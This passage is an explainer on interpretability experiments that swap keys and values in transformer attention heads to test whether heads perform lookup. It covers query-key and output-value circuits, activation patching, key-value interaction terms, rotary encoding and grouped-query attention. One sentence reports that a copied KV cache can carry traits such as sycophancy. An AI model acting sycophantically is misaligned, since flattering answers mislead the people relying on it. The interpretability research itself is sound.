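# Key and value swaps as causal tests of lookup in attention heads

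## How an attention head reads from its context

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. It carries information from earlier positions in a text to a later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model whose internal workings researchers have studied in detail, has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers.

Researchers often describe an attention head as a lookup, in which the head selects the context position whose key best matches its query and then writes the content of that position's value. If this description is right, exchanging the keys at two context positions while leaving the values alone (a key swap) should make a head that was reading from one position read from the other. Exchanging the values while leaving the keys alone (a value swap) should make the head write different content while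 still reading from the same position.

### Queries, keys and values

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds its results to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Information added to the stream stays there unless a later component cancels it. By the middle of the model, the vector at the token "John" can therefore also hold other information, such as which word came before it or whether the name has already appeared.

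Write $x_j$ for the residual stream vector at position $j$. A head has learned matrices that turn each such vector into three shorter ones:

- the query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, which sets what the reading token at position $i$ matches on;
- the key $k_j = W_K x_j$, which is what the head compares with the query;
- the value $v_j = W_V x_j$, which is what position $j$ delivers if the head attends to it.

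The head takes the dot product of the query with every key, so that vectors pointing the same way score high, and turns the scores into attention weights with the softmax function. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, divides each score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a key. In a model that reads left to right, the weight from position $i$ to position $j$ is

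$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

and the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$ the vector

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j,$$

where $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix that maps the mixed values back to the width of the stream.

If three context positions have scaled scores of 4, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and the output is almost entirely the first position's value. With scores of 1, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, and the output is a blend of the three values. The weights always sum to one, so a head always reads from at least one position.

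### Where the head reads and what it writes

The four matrices work in two pairs. Substituting the definitions into the score gives $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$, so the query and key matrices affect the score only through the product $W_Q^T W_K$. Elhage and colleagues call this product the query-key circuit, and it determines where the head reads. Position $j$ contributes $W_O W_V x_j$ to the head's output, scaled by the attention weight. The product $W_O W_V$ is the output-value circuit, which determines what the head writes.

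"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a thought experiment to justify treating a head's choice of source separately from the source's effect on the output. If we save every attention pattern from one run of the model and hold those patterns fixed in a second run, each head becomes a linear function of the vectors it reads. In a one-layer model, this separation causes errors. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because different matrices determine the choice of source and its effect, and neither matrix depends on all three words.

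The head computes the key and value at position $j$ from the same vector $x_j$. Changing a word in the prompt alters both, so if the answer changes, an experimenter cannot tell which one was responsible. To change one while holding the other fixed, a swap experiment must edit inside the head, after it has computed the keys and values.

### The likeness to a memory, and its limits

The vocabulary of queries and keys comes from information retrieval. In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) compare a key-value memory to a book with an index. A reader looks up a subject in the index, then reads about it on the page listed there. Keys act as addresses and values as content, and a system can separately tune keys to be easy to find and values to be useful once found. Such a memory is content-addressed in the loose sense that a query finds an entry by resemblance rather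 than by location.

A Hopfield network is a classical model of associative memory that recovers a stored pattern from a partial cue. In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) derived a version for continuous vectors and showed that its update rule is the attention formula. If one stored pattern is well separated from the rest, a single update retrieves it, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the separation grows.

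Their mathematics also shows that the same formula covers both lookup and blending. The rule converges to something near the average of all patterns when none stands apart, and to an average over a smaller group when a few patterns resemble one another and differ from the rest. In trained transformers, they found that heads in the first layers mostly average over everything, while heads in higher layers mostly average over subsets. Whether a particular head performs lookup or blending therefore depends on its learned weights and its input text. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026) accepts the formal equivalence but still calls the link between attention and associative memory "under-specified".

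A head may also select by position. Elhage and colleagues found a few heads in one-layer models that attend strongly to certain relative positions, including one that attends to the current token or the previous one, largely regardless of what those tokens are. Many newer models encode position by rotating parts of the query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) scored heads in the Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families on how strongly they respond to position and to content, and found that content-driven heads rely more on the slowly rotating parts, while positional heads rely more on somewhat faster ones.

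Some heads use both position and content. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) examines a head that helps a model predict closing brackets, partly by attending to the matching opening bracket. The experimenters replaced the key at that bracket with the key of a different type of opening bracket at the same position in another sequence. Mean attention to the position fell from 0.183 to 0.063, a drop of 65.5%. Because the position stayed the same, the drop must come from the content of the key. The remaining third of the attention could reflect position, or the fact that the replacement key also belonged to an opening bracket.

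A head can attend sharply to one token and still output almost nothing. Its attention weights must sum to one, so a head with no good match has to put its attention somewhere, and many heads put it on the first token. If that token's value is close to zero, so is the head's output. Elhage and colleagues describe such tokens as a resting position. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reproduced the effect by training a small model to output nothing for flagged tokens and copy its input for the others. The trained model had one token with a near-zero value, and the queries from flagged tokens attended to it. In a second model from the same paper, the heavily attended token had a value of normal size and broadcast its content, so heavy attention to one token does not by itself mean that a head is idle.

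Idle heads are fairly common in large models. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 models and found that, on average, more than 12% of heads could be zeroed on a given input while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within one percent of the original. These heads were easier to identify by the size of their outputs than by their attention weights. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that removing heads that attend mostly to the first token barely changes MMLU scores in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

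### Copying, induction and name-mover heads

Most work on lookup concerns copying heads, meaning heads whose output raises the probability of the token they attend to. In the prompt "She ordered tea. An hour later he brought the", a copying head active at the final "the" would attend to "tea" and raise its probability as the next word. Elhage and colleagues looked for copying in the weights by testing whether each head's output-value circuit tends to map tokens to themselves. They counted 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as copying heads. They regard the test as strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix can pass it and still lower the scores of some tokens when the head attends to them.

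*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two properties on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the score of the token it attends to (copying). For example, given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head attends from the second "cat" to "sat" and raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

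The mechanism needs two layers. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the vector at "sat" contains the information that "cat" preceded it. The induction head computes its key at "sat" from that information and its value from "sat" itself. The query at the second "cat" then matches the key. Because the key and value at one position describe different words, induction heads are a natural place to try testing their effects separately.

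Name-mover heads come from the work of Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, on how GPT-2 small continues prompts like this one: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary". The field has kept their labels for the positions in this prompt:

| Label | Token | Role |
|---|---|---|
| IO | "Mary" | the indirect object, and the correct answer |
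| S1 | first "John" | the subject, first mention |
| S2 | second "John" | the subject, second mention |
| END | final "to" | the position from which the model predicts |

A name-mover head is active at END, attends to a name earlier in the sentence, and raises the probability of that name as the next word. Wang and colleagues identified three in GPT-2 small: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, counting from zero). On average, these heads place 0.59 of their attention on IO. To test whether these heads copy names in general, they passed the vector at each name through a head's output-value circuit, as though the head had attended perfectly to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

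### Scoring a head by where it attends

An attention-pattern check scores a head only by its attention weights. The best-known example is the induction score. The experimenter takes a sequence of $N$ tokens, repeats it once, and measures how much attention each token in the second copy pays to the token after its first occurrence. In the form that Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, use, with $N = 1000$,

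$$I = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} A_{N+t,\,t+1},$$

where the token at position $t$ recurs at position $N+t$.

For the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, the second A is at position 6, and the formula counts its attention to position 2, which holds B. A score of 1 means that the head puts all its attention on the predicted positions. Olsson and colleagues compute a similar score on 25 random tokens repeated four times. Random tokens prevent a head from finding the right position through familiar word pairs, as it could in ordinary text.

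The formula doesn't include the values, so a head could score close to 1 and still output a vector of zeros, or one that makes the predicted token less likely. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that attend to names much as name movers do but lower those names' scores.

### Ablation, activation patching and logit difference

Causal methods change something inside the model and measure what happens to its answer. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zeros (zero ablation) or with an average over other prompts (mean ablation). Wang and colleagues prefer mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the usual average. Ablation can understate a component's importance because other heads sometimes take over. When they removed the name movers in GPT-2 small, several "backup" heads began copying the name instead.

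Activation patching is more targeted. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure that uses two prompts differing in one respect. In the store example, the second prompt could have "Mary gave a drink to" in its main clause, which makes "John" the right answer. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, the donor, and saves an internal activation, such as one head's output at END. The experimenter then runs the model on the other prompt, the recipient, replacing the corresponding activation with the saved one. If the answer moves towards the donor's, the activation carried some of the difference between the two prompts. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of anything the prompts share, such as grammar or the fact that a name must come next.

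Patching a head's whole output does not show whether the head read from a different position or read different content from the same position. To test the lookup claim more precisely, researchers can patch only the keys or only the values and check whether the model's answer changes as the claim predicts.

The usual measure of change is the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a candidate token before it converts scores to probabilities, and the logit difference is the score of one candidate minus that of another, here "Mary" minus "John". Over 100,000 prompts of this kind Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 in GPT-2 small. On a single prompt, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". To compare patches, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the result on a scale set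 by the two unpatched runs:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{recipient}}}{LD_{\text{donor}} - LD_{\text{recipient}}}$$

A score of zero means the patch had no effect, and a score of one means it fully restored the donor's preference. *For What Reason?* (2026) applies such a normalised measure to the choice between "able" and "unable". Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference over raw probability partly because probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely.

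## What the lookup claim predicts when keys and values are exchanged

### Three premises

The lookup claim combines three premises, and a head can satisfy some of them without the others.

- Matching: a position receives attention because of the content of its key, so the attention follows if that content moves elsewhere.
- Delivery: what the head writes comes from the value at the position it selects.
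- Effect: what the head writes changes the model's answer.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement in programming terms. A pointer at the reading token forms the query, an address at an earlier token forms the key, and attention brings forward the payload next to the address.

A head could satisfy all three premises whether it raises the score of the token it attends to, as copying heads do, or lowers it. An experimenter therefore has to state the expected direction of the effect in advance.

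Suppose a prompt has "hat" at position 1 and "cup" at position 2, and the query matches the key at position 1. Let $A_j$ be the attention weight on position $j$, and let $c_j$ be the amount that the value at position $j$ would add to the logit difference, "hat" minus "cup", if the head gave that position all its attention. If the rest of the model responds roughly linearly to the head's output, the head adds about $\sum_j A_j c_j$ to the logit difference. In a copying head, $c_1$ is positive and $c_2$ is negative.

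Exchanging the two keys exchanges their scores. The softmax denominator sums over all positions, so it stays the same. The weights $A_1$ and $A_2$ trade places, and every other weight keeps its old size. The head's contribution changes by

$$-(A_1 - A_2)(c_1 - c_2).$$

Exchanging the two values leaves the weights unchanged and swaps $c_1$ and $c_2$, which gives the same expression as exchanging the keys. Exchanging both the keys and the values pairs each value with its original weight, so the change is zero.

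The size of a swap's effect depends on how much the head's attention to the two names differs and how much the names' contributions differ. If a name mover gave the correct name its average weight of 0.59 and the other name nothing, a swap would shift the logit difference by only 0.59 times the gap between the two names' contributions.

Swapping keys and values together cannot change the output of any softmax head, because the head sums weight times value over positions and the order of the terms makes no difference. The joint swap is therefore a good check that the edit was made correctly, but weak evidence for lookup. It becomes more informative when the experimenter moves the content of the keys but leaves in place the part that encodes position, because a head that selects by position then gives a different result.

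### A worked example with two pairs

Suppose the context has two positions, with keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and values $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A query of $(4,0)$ gives unscaled scores of 4 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.982 and 0.018. A query of $(1,0)$ points the same way but matches the first key more weakly, with unscaled scores of 1 and 0 and weights of about 0.731 and 0.269.

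| Edit | Weights, query (4,0) | Output, query (4,0) | Weights, query (1,0) | Output, query (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.982, 0.018 | (0.982, 0.018) | 0.731, 0.269 | (0.731, 0.269) |
| Key swap | 0.018, 0.982 | (0.018, 0.982) | 0.269, 0.731 | (0.269, 0.731) |
| Value swap | 0.982, 0.018 | (0.018, 0.982) | 0.731, 0.269 | (0.269, 0.731) |
| Joint swap | 0.018, 0.982 | (0.982, 0.018) | 0.269, 0.731 | (0.731, 0.269) |

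Swapping either the keys or the values alone reverses the output, and swapping both restores it. The attention weights differ between the key swap and the value swap, but the output vector is the same, so both swaps have the same effect on everything downstream of the head.

With the weaker query, each swap changes the output by 0.462 per coordinate instead of 0.964. For two positions with a score gap of $s$, the change is $\tanh(s/2)$, which falls to zero as the scores become equal. Neither swap would therefore change the output of a head that weights all positions equally, even if the answer depended heavily on that head's values.

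A graded effect can also fail to flip the model's answer. Suppose the logit difference between "hat" and "cup" is the first output coordinate minus the second, plus 0.6 from the rest of the model. With the strong query, a swap lowers the logit difference from 1.56 to −0.36, and the answer becomes "cup". With the weak query, it lowers the difference from 1.06 to 0.14, and the answer is still "hat". The swap reverses the sign of the head's contribution in both cases, but an experimenter who counted only flipped answers would record a success in the first and a failure in the second. This is one reason to measure the logit difference.

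The same nonlinearity causes errors in attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many patches from a single gradient instead of rerunning the model for each one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that the method misses important keys and queries when attention is saturated, meaning that a weight is so close to 0 or 1 that small changes in the score barely move it. In the example, linear extrapolation from the gradient predicts that a key swap with the strong query will change the output by 0.14 per coordinate, but the true change is 0.964. With the weak query, the prediction of 0.39 is much closer to the true 0.462. Kramár and colleagues fixed the problem by recomputing the softmax for each key or query patch and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

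### The key, value and interaction terms

In the example, each swap alone has a large effect, but the joint swap has none. Adding the separate effects would therefore give the wrong answer for the joint swap. *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives* (Huang, Chlon and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects.

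Let $y = \sum_j A_j v_j$ be the head's mixture of values before the edit. Let $A'_j$ be the weights after the key edit, and let $\varepsilon_j$ be the change in the value at position $j$. For a fixed query, the change in the mixture is

$$\Delta y = \underbrace{\sum_j (A'_j - A_j)(v_j - y)}_{\text{key term}} + \underbrace{\sum_j A_j\,\varepsilon_j}_{\text{value term}} + \underbrace{\sum_j (A'_j - A_j)\,\varepsilon_j}_{\text{interaction term}}.$$

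The key term is the effect of moving attention among the old values. (Subtracting $y$ doesn't change the sum, because the changes in weight add up to zero.) The value term is the effect of changing the values under the old attention weights. The interaction term is the effect of changed values gaining or losing attention because of the key edit.

In the two-pair example, the weights change by −0.964 and +0.964. The value at position 1 changes by $(-1,1)$ and the value at position 2 by $(1,-1)$. The terms are then:

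| Term | Query (4,0) | Query (1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Key | (−0.964, 0.964) | (−0.462, 0.462) |
| Value | (−0.964, 0.964) | (−0.462, 0.462) |
| Interaction | (1.928, −1.928) | (0.924, −0.924) |
| Total | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The interaction between the key swap and the value swap is twice the size of either swap's effect alone and has the opposite sign, so it cancels both effects. This holds for any exchange of two complete keys and their values.

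An experimenter can measure the interaction without the formula by running the model four times: unedited, with the key edit, with the value edit, and with both edits. The interaction is the result with both edits, minus the key-only result, minus the value-only result, plus the unedited result. For the first output coordinate under the strong query, that is 0.982 − 0.018 − 0.018 + 0.982, or 1.928.

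The size of a "value effect" depends on how you divide the total. Huang and colleagues also write their result with only two terms, weighting the value changes by the new attention instead of the old, which makes the interaction part of the value term. In the example, this changes the value effect on the first coordinate from −0.964 to +0.964, although the head is the same. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) makes a similar choice one step earlier in the computation, where it splits a change in attention scores into a key term and a query term. It multiplies the change in the key by the new query, so the key term includes the interaction. Key and value effects from different papers are comparable only if the papers divide the total in the same way.

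### How large the interaction is in trained models

Huang and colleagues tested the formula on two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. For the list retrieval task, each prompt contained eight records such as "Entity 06: B", followed by a question asking for one entity's label. The donor prompt moved the entity numbers around the list and flipped every label. For the sentiment classification task, the donor prompt flipped the labels on eight worked examples.

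For each record or example, the researchers replaced the keys, the values, or both with those from the same tokens in the donor prompt. They edited all the heads in a layer at once and kept the original query. Six combinations of model, task and layer, with 32 prompt pairs each, gave 4,608 edits. Another 512 edits at reduced strength brought the total to 5,120.

One of their prompt pairs shows why the interaction between key and value swaps matters. The question is which label Entity 06 has. In the original prompt, record 6 reads "Entity 06: B" and record 3 reads "Entity 03: A". In the donor, record 3 reads "Entity 06: B". If only record 3's key is replaced with the donor's, a lookup head should attend to record 3 and output its old label, A. If only the value is replaced, the output should barely change, because the head isn't attending to record 3. If both are replaced, the head should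 attend to record 3 and output B, which is also the original answer. Adding the effects of the two separate swaps therefore predicts a move towards A that should not occur when both are replaced.

Huang and colleagues predicted how each joint edit would affect the answer. They computed the change in the layer's attention output exactly, then used a gradient from the unedited run to estimate that change's effect on the answer through the rest of the model. They made each prediction with and without the interaction term and compared both versions with the change they measured in the edited model. The table gives average absolute sizes, in units of the logit difference between A and B.

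| Model, task and layer | Joint effect | Measured interaction | Error without interaction term | Error with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, retrieval, 18 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.000004 |
| 0.5B, sentiment, 18 | 0.0079 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 | 0.00003 |
| 1.5B, retrieval, 14 | 0.0083 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.00008 |
| 1.5B, retrieval, 21 | 0.0990 | 0.1158 | 0.1079 | 0.0078 |
| 1.5B, sentiment, 14 | 0.0123 | 0.0033 | 0.0032 | 0.0003 |
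| 1.5B, sentiment, 21 | 0.1085 | 0.1100 | 0.1096 | 0.0045 |

Keeping the interaction term cut the error by 89.3% to 99.6%. At layer 21 of the larger model, predictions without it were slightly worse than predicting no change. The errors without the term were about as large as the measured interactions, as one would expect if the interaction were the main thing missing.

The absolute effects are small. A change of 0.1 in the logit difference shifts the odds between the two labels by about ten percent. In the retrieval task, the effects are small partly because only two of the eight records matter to the question: the one that names the entity in the original and the one that names it in the donor.

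The separate effects of keys and values come closer to adding up when the edit is weak. If the experimenter moves the keys and values a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the donor's, the interaction shrinks roughly as $\alpha^2$. In the two-pair example with the strong query, moving both a tenth of the way gives a key term of −0.021 on the first coordinate, a value term of −0.096 and an interaction of 0.004. Full swaps are far from this weak-edit regime. On the layer-21 retrieval task, an approximation that kept only the leading part of the interaction had an average error of 0.0002 at a tenth of full strength and 0.088 at full strength, where the exact term had an error of 0.008.

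These results provide little evidence about whether the edited heads perform lookup, because the formula holds for every softmax head. It predicted the smaller model's responses very accurately even though that model answered only 46.9% of the retrieval prompts correctly, which is about chance for two labels. The experiment does show, for two models from one family, that an experimenter can't infer the result of a joint edit from the two single edits and has to run the joint edit.

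### What rival accounts predict

A head can attend to the right token for reasons other than lookup. The table compares lookup by a copying head with four alternatives. The predictions are for a query that originally matches the position holding "hat" and a key swap that exchanges the content of the two keys but not their position information. The last three columns give the change in the logit difference.

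| Account | Attention after key swap | Key swap | Value swap | Joint swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup by a copying head | Moves | Towards "cup" | Towards "cup" | None |
| The head reads a fixed position | Stays | None | Towards "cup" | Towards "cup" |
| The reading token already carries the answer | May move | None | None | None |
| The head attends but writes nothing relevant | May move | None | None | None |
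| The head writes against what it attends to | Moves | Towards "hat" | Towards "hat" | None |

A head that reads a fixed position can look like a lookup head when the right answer always sits in the same place in the prompts. A value swap gives the same result for both, so telling them apart requires a key swap or a joint swap. These swaps also fail if the experimenter moves the position information along with the content, because the fixed-position head's attention then follows the position signal to its new place. The bracket-matching head in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* relies heavily on content. Its strongest attention falls on the matching bracket in 17.6% of cases. This rate is 15.3% when only the parts of the key and query without position rotation contribute to the score, and 0.04% when only the rotated parts do.

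If the reading token already carries the answer, the answer may cause the head's attention rather than result from it. This happens in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that the head attends to earlier copies of the token the model is predicting. They calculated from the head's weights alone that, for 95.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the reading position holds a prediction of that token, the best-matching key is the token's own. Someone who saw only the attention pattern could easily conclude that the head was fetching the answer.

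The same head also lowers the scores of tokens it attends to. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", and head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. In the formula, $c_1$ is negative and $c_2$ is positive, so both single swaps change the logit difference in the direction opposite to copying. Such a head still satisfies the matching, delivery and effect premises, but it is not a copying head. An experimenter who recorded the size of each effect without its sign would miss the difference.

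Idle heads attend strongly but write little. *Contribution Weights* (2026) separates each token's contribution to a head's output into its attention weight, the size of its value and the direction of that value. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention and value size had a correlation of −0.29, so tokens with more attention tended to have smaller values. A large value can also be irrelevant if it adds equally to the scores of both candidates.

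When testing such heads, the choice of replacement value matters. In vision models, *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* compared several edits to heavily attended tokens with near-zero values. Setting those values to exactly zero, or replacing them with values from similar tokens, barely changed the model's final representations, but substituting an ordinary value disrupted them. The disruption shows that later layers respond to whatever the head passes on, but not that the original value had any effect. The same problem arises if a key swap moves the head's attention from an idle position to an ordinary word. The "none" entries in the table therefore apply to exchanges between two candidate answers, neither of which the head normally writes in a way that matters.

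Together, the key swap and the value swap separate every account in the table except two. If the reading token already carries the answer, or if the head writes nothing relevant, no swap should change the model's answer. The head's output can help distinguish these two cases. If a swap changes that output in a direction that would favour "cup" but the model's answer stays the same, the head is writing something relevant that the answer does not depend on. If the output barely changes, the head writes little that is relevant.

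### When no change is the right prediction

A swap that has no effect is evidence against lookup only if it exchanged only the keys or only the values. Exchanging the whole residual stream vectors at two positions exchanges both, so lookup predicts that the answer will stay the same.

Prakash and colleagues studied a related case in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the question asks what one of them believes a container holds. They proposed that the model labels each character and object by its order in the story, then copies the label to the drink's token, where it serves as an address, and to the question, where it serves as a pointer. Exchanging the labels at their source should change the address and the pointer together, so the answer should not change because the two still match.

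They exchanged the labels at the source while holding the vector at each drink's token fixed, so that only the pointer changed. When they made this edit between layers 20 and 34, the model gave the other drink. Exchanging the labels without fixing the vectors did not have this effect, so an experimenter who ran only that simpler edit might have concluded that the labels played no part in retrieval.

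### Giving each account its own answer

With only two candidate answers, different accounts often predict the same one. "Cup" could result from a successful key swap, a successful value swap, or an edit that damaged the model enough to make it guess, since guessing would produce "cup" about half the time. A donor prompt with new words can separate these possibilities.

For example, the recipient prompt could be "Ann has a hat, Bob has a cup, Eve has a pen. Ann has a", and the donor prompt "Bob has a map, Ann has a fan, Eve has a box. Eve has a". If the key at each object carries the name before it, the value carries the object, and the head performs lookup, then each edit leads to a different word.

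| What comes from the donor | Lookup | Head always reads the first object | Reading token already carries the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | hat | hat | hat |
| Keys | cup | hat | hat |
| Values | map | map | hat |
| Keys and values | fan | map | hat |
| The reading token's vector | pen | hat | box |

When only the donor's keys are swapped in, the lookup claim predicts "cup", because "Ann" now matches the second position, which still holds the recipient's value. When only the donor's values are swapped in, it predicts "map", because "Ann" still matches the first position, which now holds the donor's value. When both are swapped in, it predicts "fan", the donor's value at the second position. If the edit had merely damaged the model, there would be no particular reason to expect the predicted word over the other five.

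The last row uses a different intervention to help test the account that no key or value swap could isolate. The experimenter copies the reading token's whole vector from the donor into the recipient at a layer before the head reads. If that vector holds only a request for Eve's object, the head looks up the object in the recipient's text and the model answers "pen". If it already holds the donor's answer, the model answers "box".

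Prakash and colleagues observed both outcomes in the same model, at different depths. In one example, the original answer is coffee and the donor's answer is tea. Copying the final token's vector from the donor run at any layer between 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", the other drink in the original story, which neither unedited run would have given. Copying it after layer 56 produced "tea". The final token therefore held a pointer in the earlier layers and the answer itself in the later ones. This matters when testing a single head, because a head that attends to the right drink after layer 56 does so too late to have supplied the answer.

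Other experiments apply the same idea to narrower questions. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaces only the value that a head reads at a name's first mention, using the value from a prompt with a different name there. The new name's score should rise if the head copies the name, but not if the head only registers that some name has been repeated. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses five possible answers, one for each kind of information that a patch could carry.

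Even a carefully designed experiment can leave two accounts with the same prediction. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) built pairs of prompts for which three accounts of how a model retrieves a linked word would each predict a different answer. In their example, the unedited model answers "tea". After a patch from the donor prompt to the final token, retrieval by position predicts "jam", retrieval through the linked name predicts "ale", and retrieval through a direct pointer to the donor's answer predicts "pie". But the model would also produce "pie" if the patch had simply carried over the donor's finished answer. They acknowledged that these prompts could not separate the two explanations and ran a further experiment to do so.

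## Where the edit is made and what it must be compared with

Experimenters can change a key or a value at several places, from the words of the prompt down to the numbers that one head reads. Most of these edits also change other things, and experimenters need to know what those are before they can count a result as evidence for or against lookup.

| Where the edit is made | What else changes |
|---|---|
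| Words of the prompt | Queries, keys and values in every layer, at the new word and at later tokens |
| One token's residual state | That token's query, key and value in every head from that layer on, and whatever later tokens read from it |
| Cached keys and values | What every head reads from the cache, but not the states of tokens the model has already processed |
| Keys or values read by one head | That head's output, and later computation that depends on it |
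| Attention weights | How much the head reads of each value, whatever the keys contain |

### From the prompt down to one head

A new word in the prompt changes more than its own key and value. Later tokens can attend to it, so their states change too, and each layer computes new queries, keys and values from those altered states.

Editing one token's residual state leaves the prompt's words unchanged, but the effect depends heavily on the layer. Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, made this edit at the final token in tasks where a model answers a question about a text. Suppose the donor prompt contains a story and a question about its city, and the recipient prompt contains a different story and a question about its main character. In Pythia-2.8b, copying the donor's state before layer 13 changed nothing. At layers 15 and 16, the model answered the donor's question about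 the recipient's story, as accurately as it answers unedited prompts. After layer 27, it gave the answer to the donor prompt. They found a similar pattern in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task. A residual edit at a context token also changes the key and the value together.

Models usually store the keys and values of tokens they have already processed in the KV cache. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, copied this cache from a fine-tuned model into the original model and vice versa. Tokens that the model processes after such an edit attend to the new keys and values, while the states of earlier tokens stay the same. Loos and Eberle had to run both models on the last prompt token, one to supply its key and value and the other to choose the first word of the answer. Including this token in the copied cache made a substantial difference for traits such as sycophancy. The experiment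 shows that the cache can carry a trait, but because they replaced keys and values together, it does not show which of the two carries it.

An experimenter can also set the attention weights directly. This tests delivery and effect but bypasses matching, since the keys no longer determine where the head reads. Gandikota and colleagues block attention to a token by setting its score to an extremely negative number before the softmax. The softmax then shares the lost weight among the remaining tokens, so the head reads more from them.

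### Moving a key before or after rotation

In models with rotary position encoding, an experimenter who moves a key has to decide whether its position moves with it. The model rotates each key after computing it from the residual stream and leaves the values unrotated, as the equations in *GTA* (2025) show. The score then depends on the distance between the two tokens:

$$\text{score}_{ij} \propto q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j,$$

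where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key before rotation and $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for that distance. *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) points out that, even for a fixed query, this rotation is different for every cached position.

Suppose the query is at position 10 and an experimenter moves a key from position 5 to position 2. If they move the key after rotation, the head scores it as though it were still five tokens back. If they move it before rotation, the model rotates it for its new position, eight tokens back. The difference can be calculated for a pair of coordinates that turns by one radian per token, if the query and key have length one and point the same way before rotation. Moving the rotated key keeps this pair's contribution to the score at cos 5, or 0.28, while moving the unrotated key changes it to cos 8, or −0.15. For a pair that turns by only 0.01 radians per token,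 the two contributions are 0.999 and 0.997, so the choice would barely affect the scores of a head that relies on slow rotations.

To separate lookup from fixed-position reading, the experimenter should exchange the keys before rotation. Even an unrotated key may contain positional information that earlier layers wrote into the residual stream. Gandikota and colleagues avoid choosing between swapping before and after rotation by copying each key to the same position in a second run, where the rotation is identical.

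### When several heads share a key

Many open models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, use grouped-query attention, in which each head in a group has its own queries but all of them share one set of keys and values. The cache therefore holds a single key and value per token for each group (*PeekKV*, 2026). *MetaSteer* (2026) notes that changing a shared key alters the attention pattern of every head in the group, each in a different way because their queries differ.

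Gandikota and colleagues worked with Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model in which four heads share each set of keys. They left the shared keys unchanged and recomputed one head's scores for the image tokens, using the recipient's query and the donor's keys. The other three heads still used the original keys, and the edited head's values and text-token scores stayed the same.

They edited values in a similar way, by adding a correction to one head's output $o$:

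$$o' = o + \sum_{s \in S} A_s\,(v'_s - v_s).$$

Here $S$ is the set of edited tokens, $A_s$ is the recipient's own attention weight on token $s$, and $v_s$ and $v'_s$ are the old and new values. Both edits apply only while the model processes one chosen token. Tokens between the image and the chosen token never attend to the altered keys or values, so the change cannot reach the chosen token through them.

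### Swapping keys and values between factual prompts

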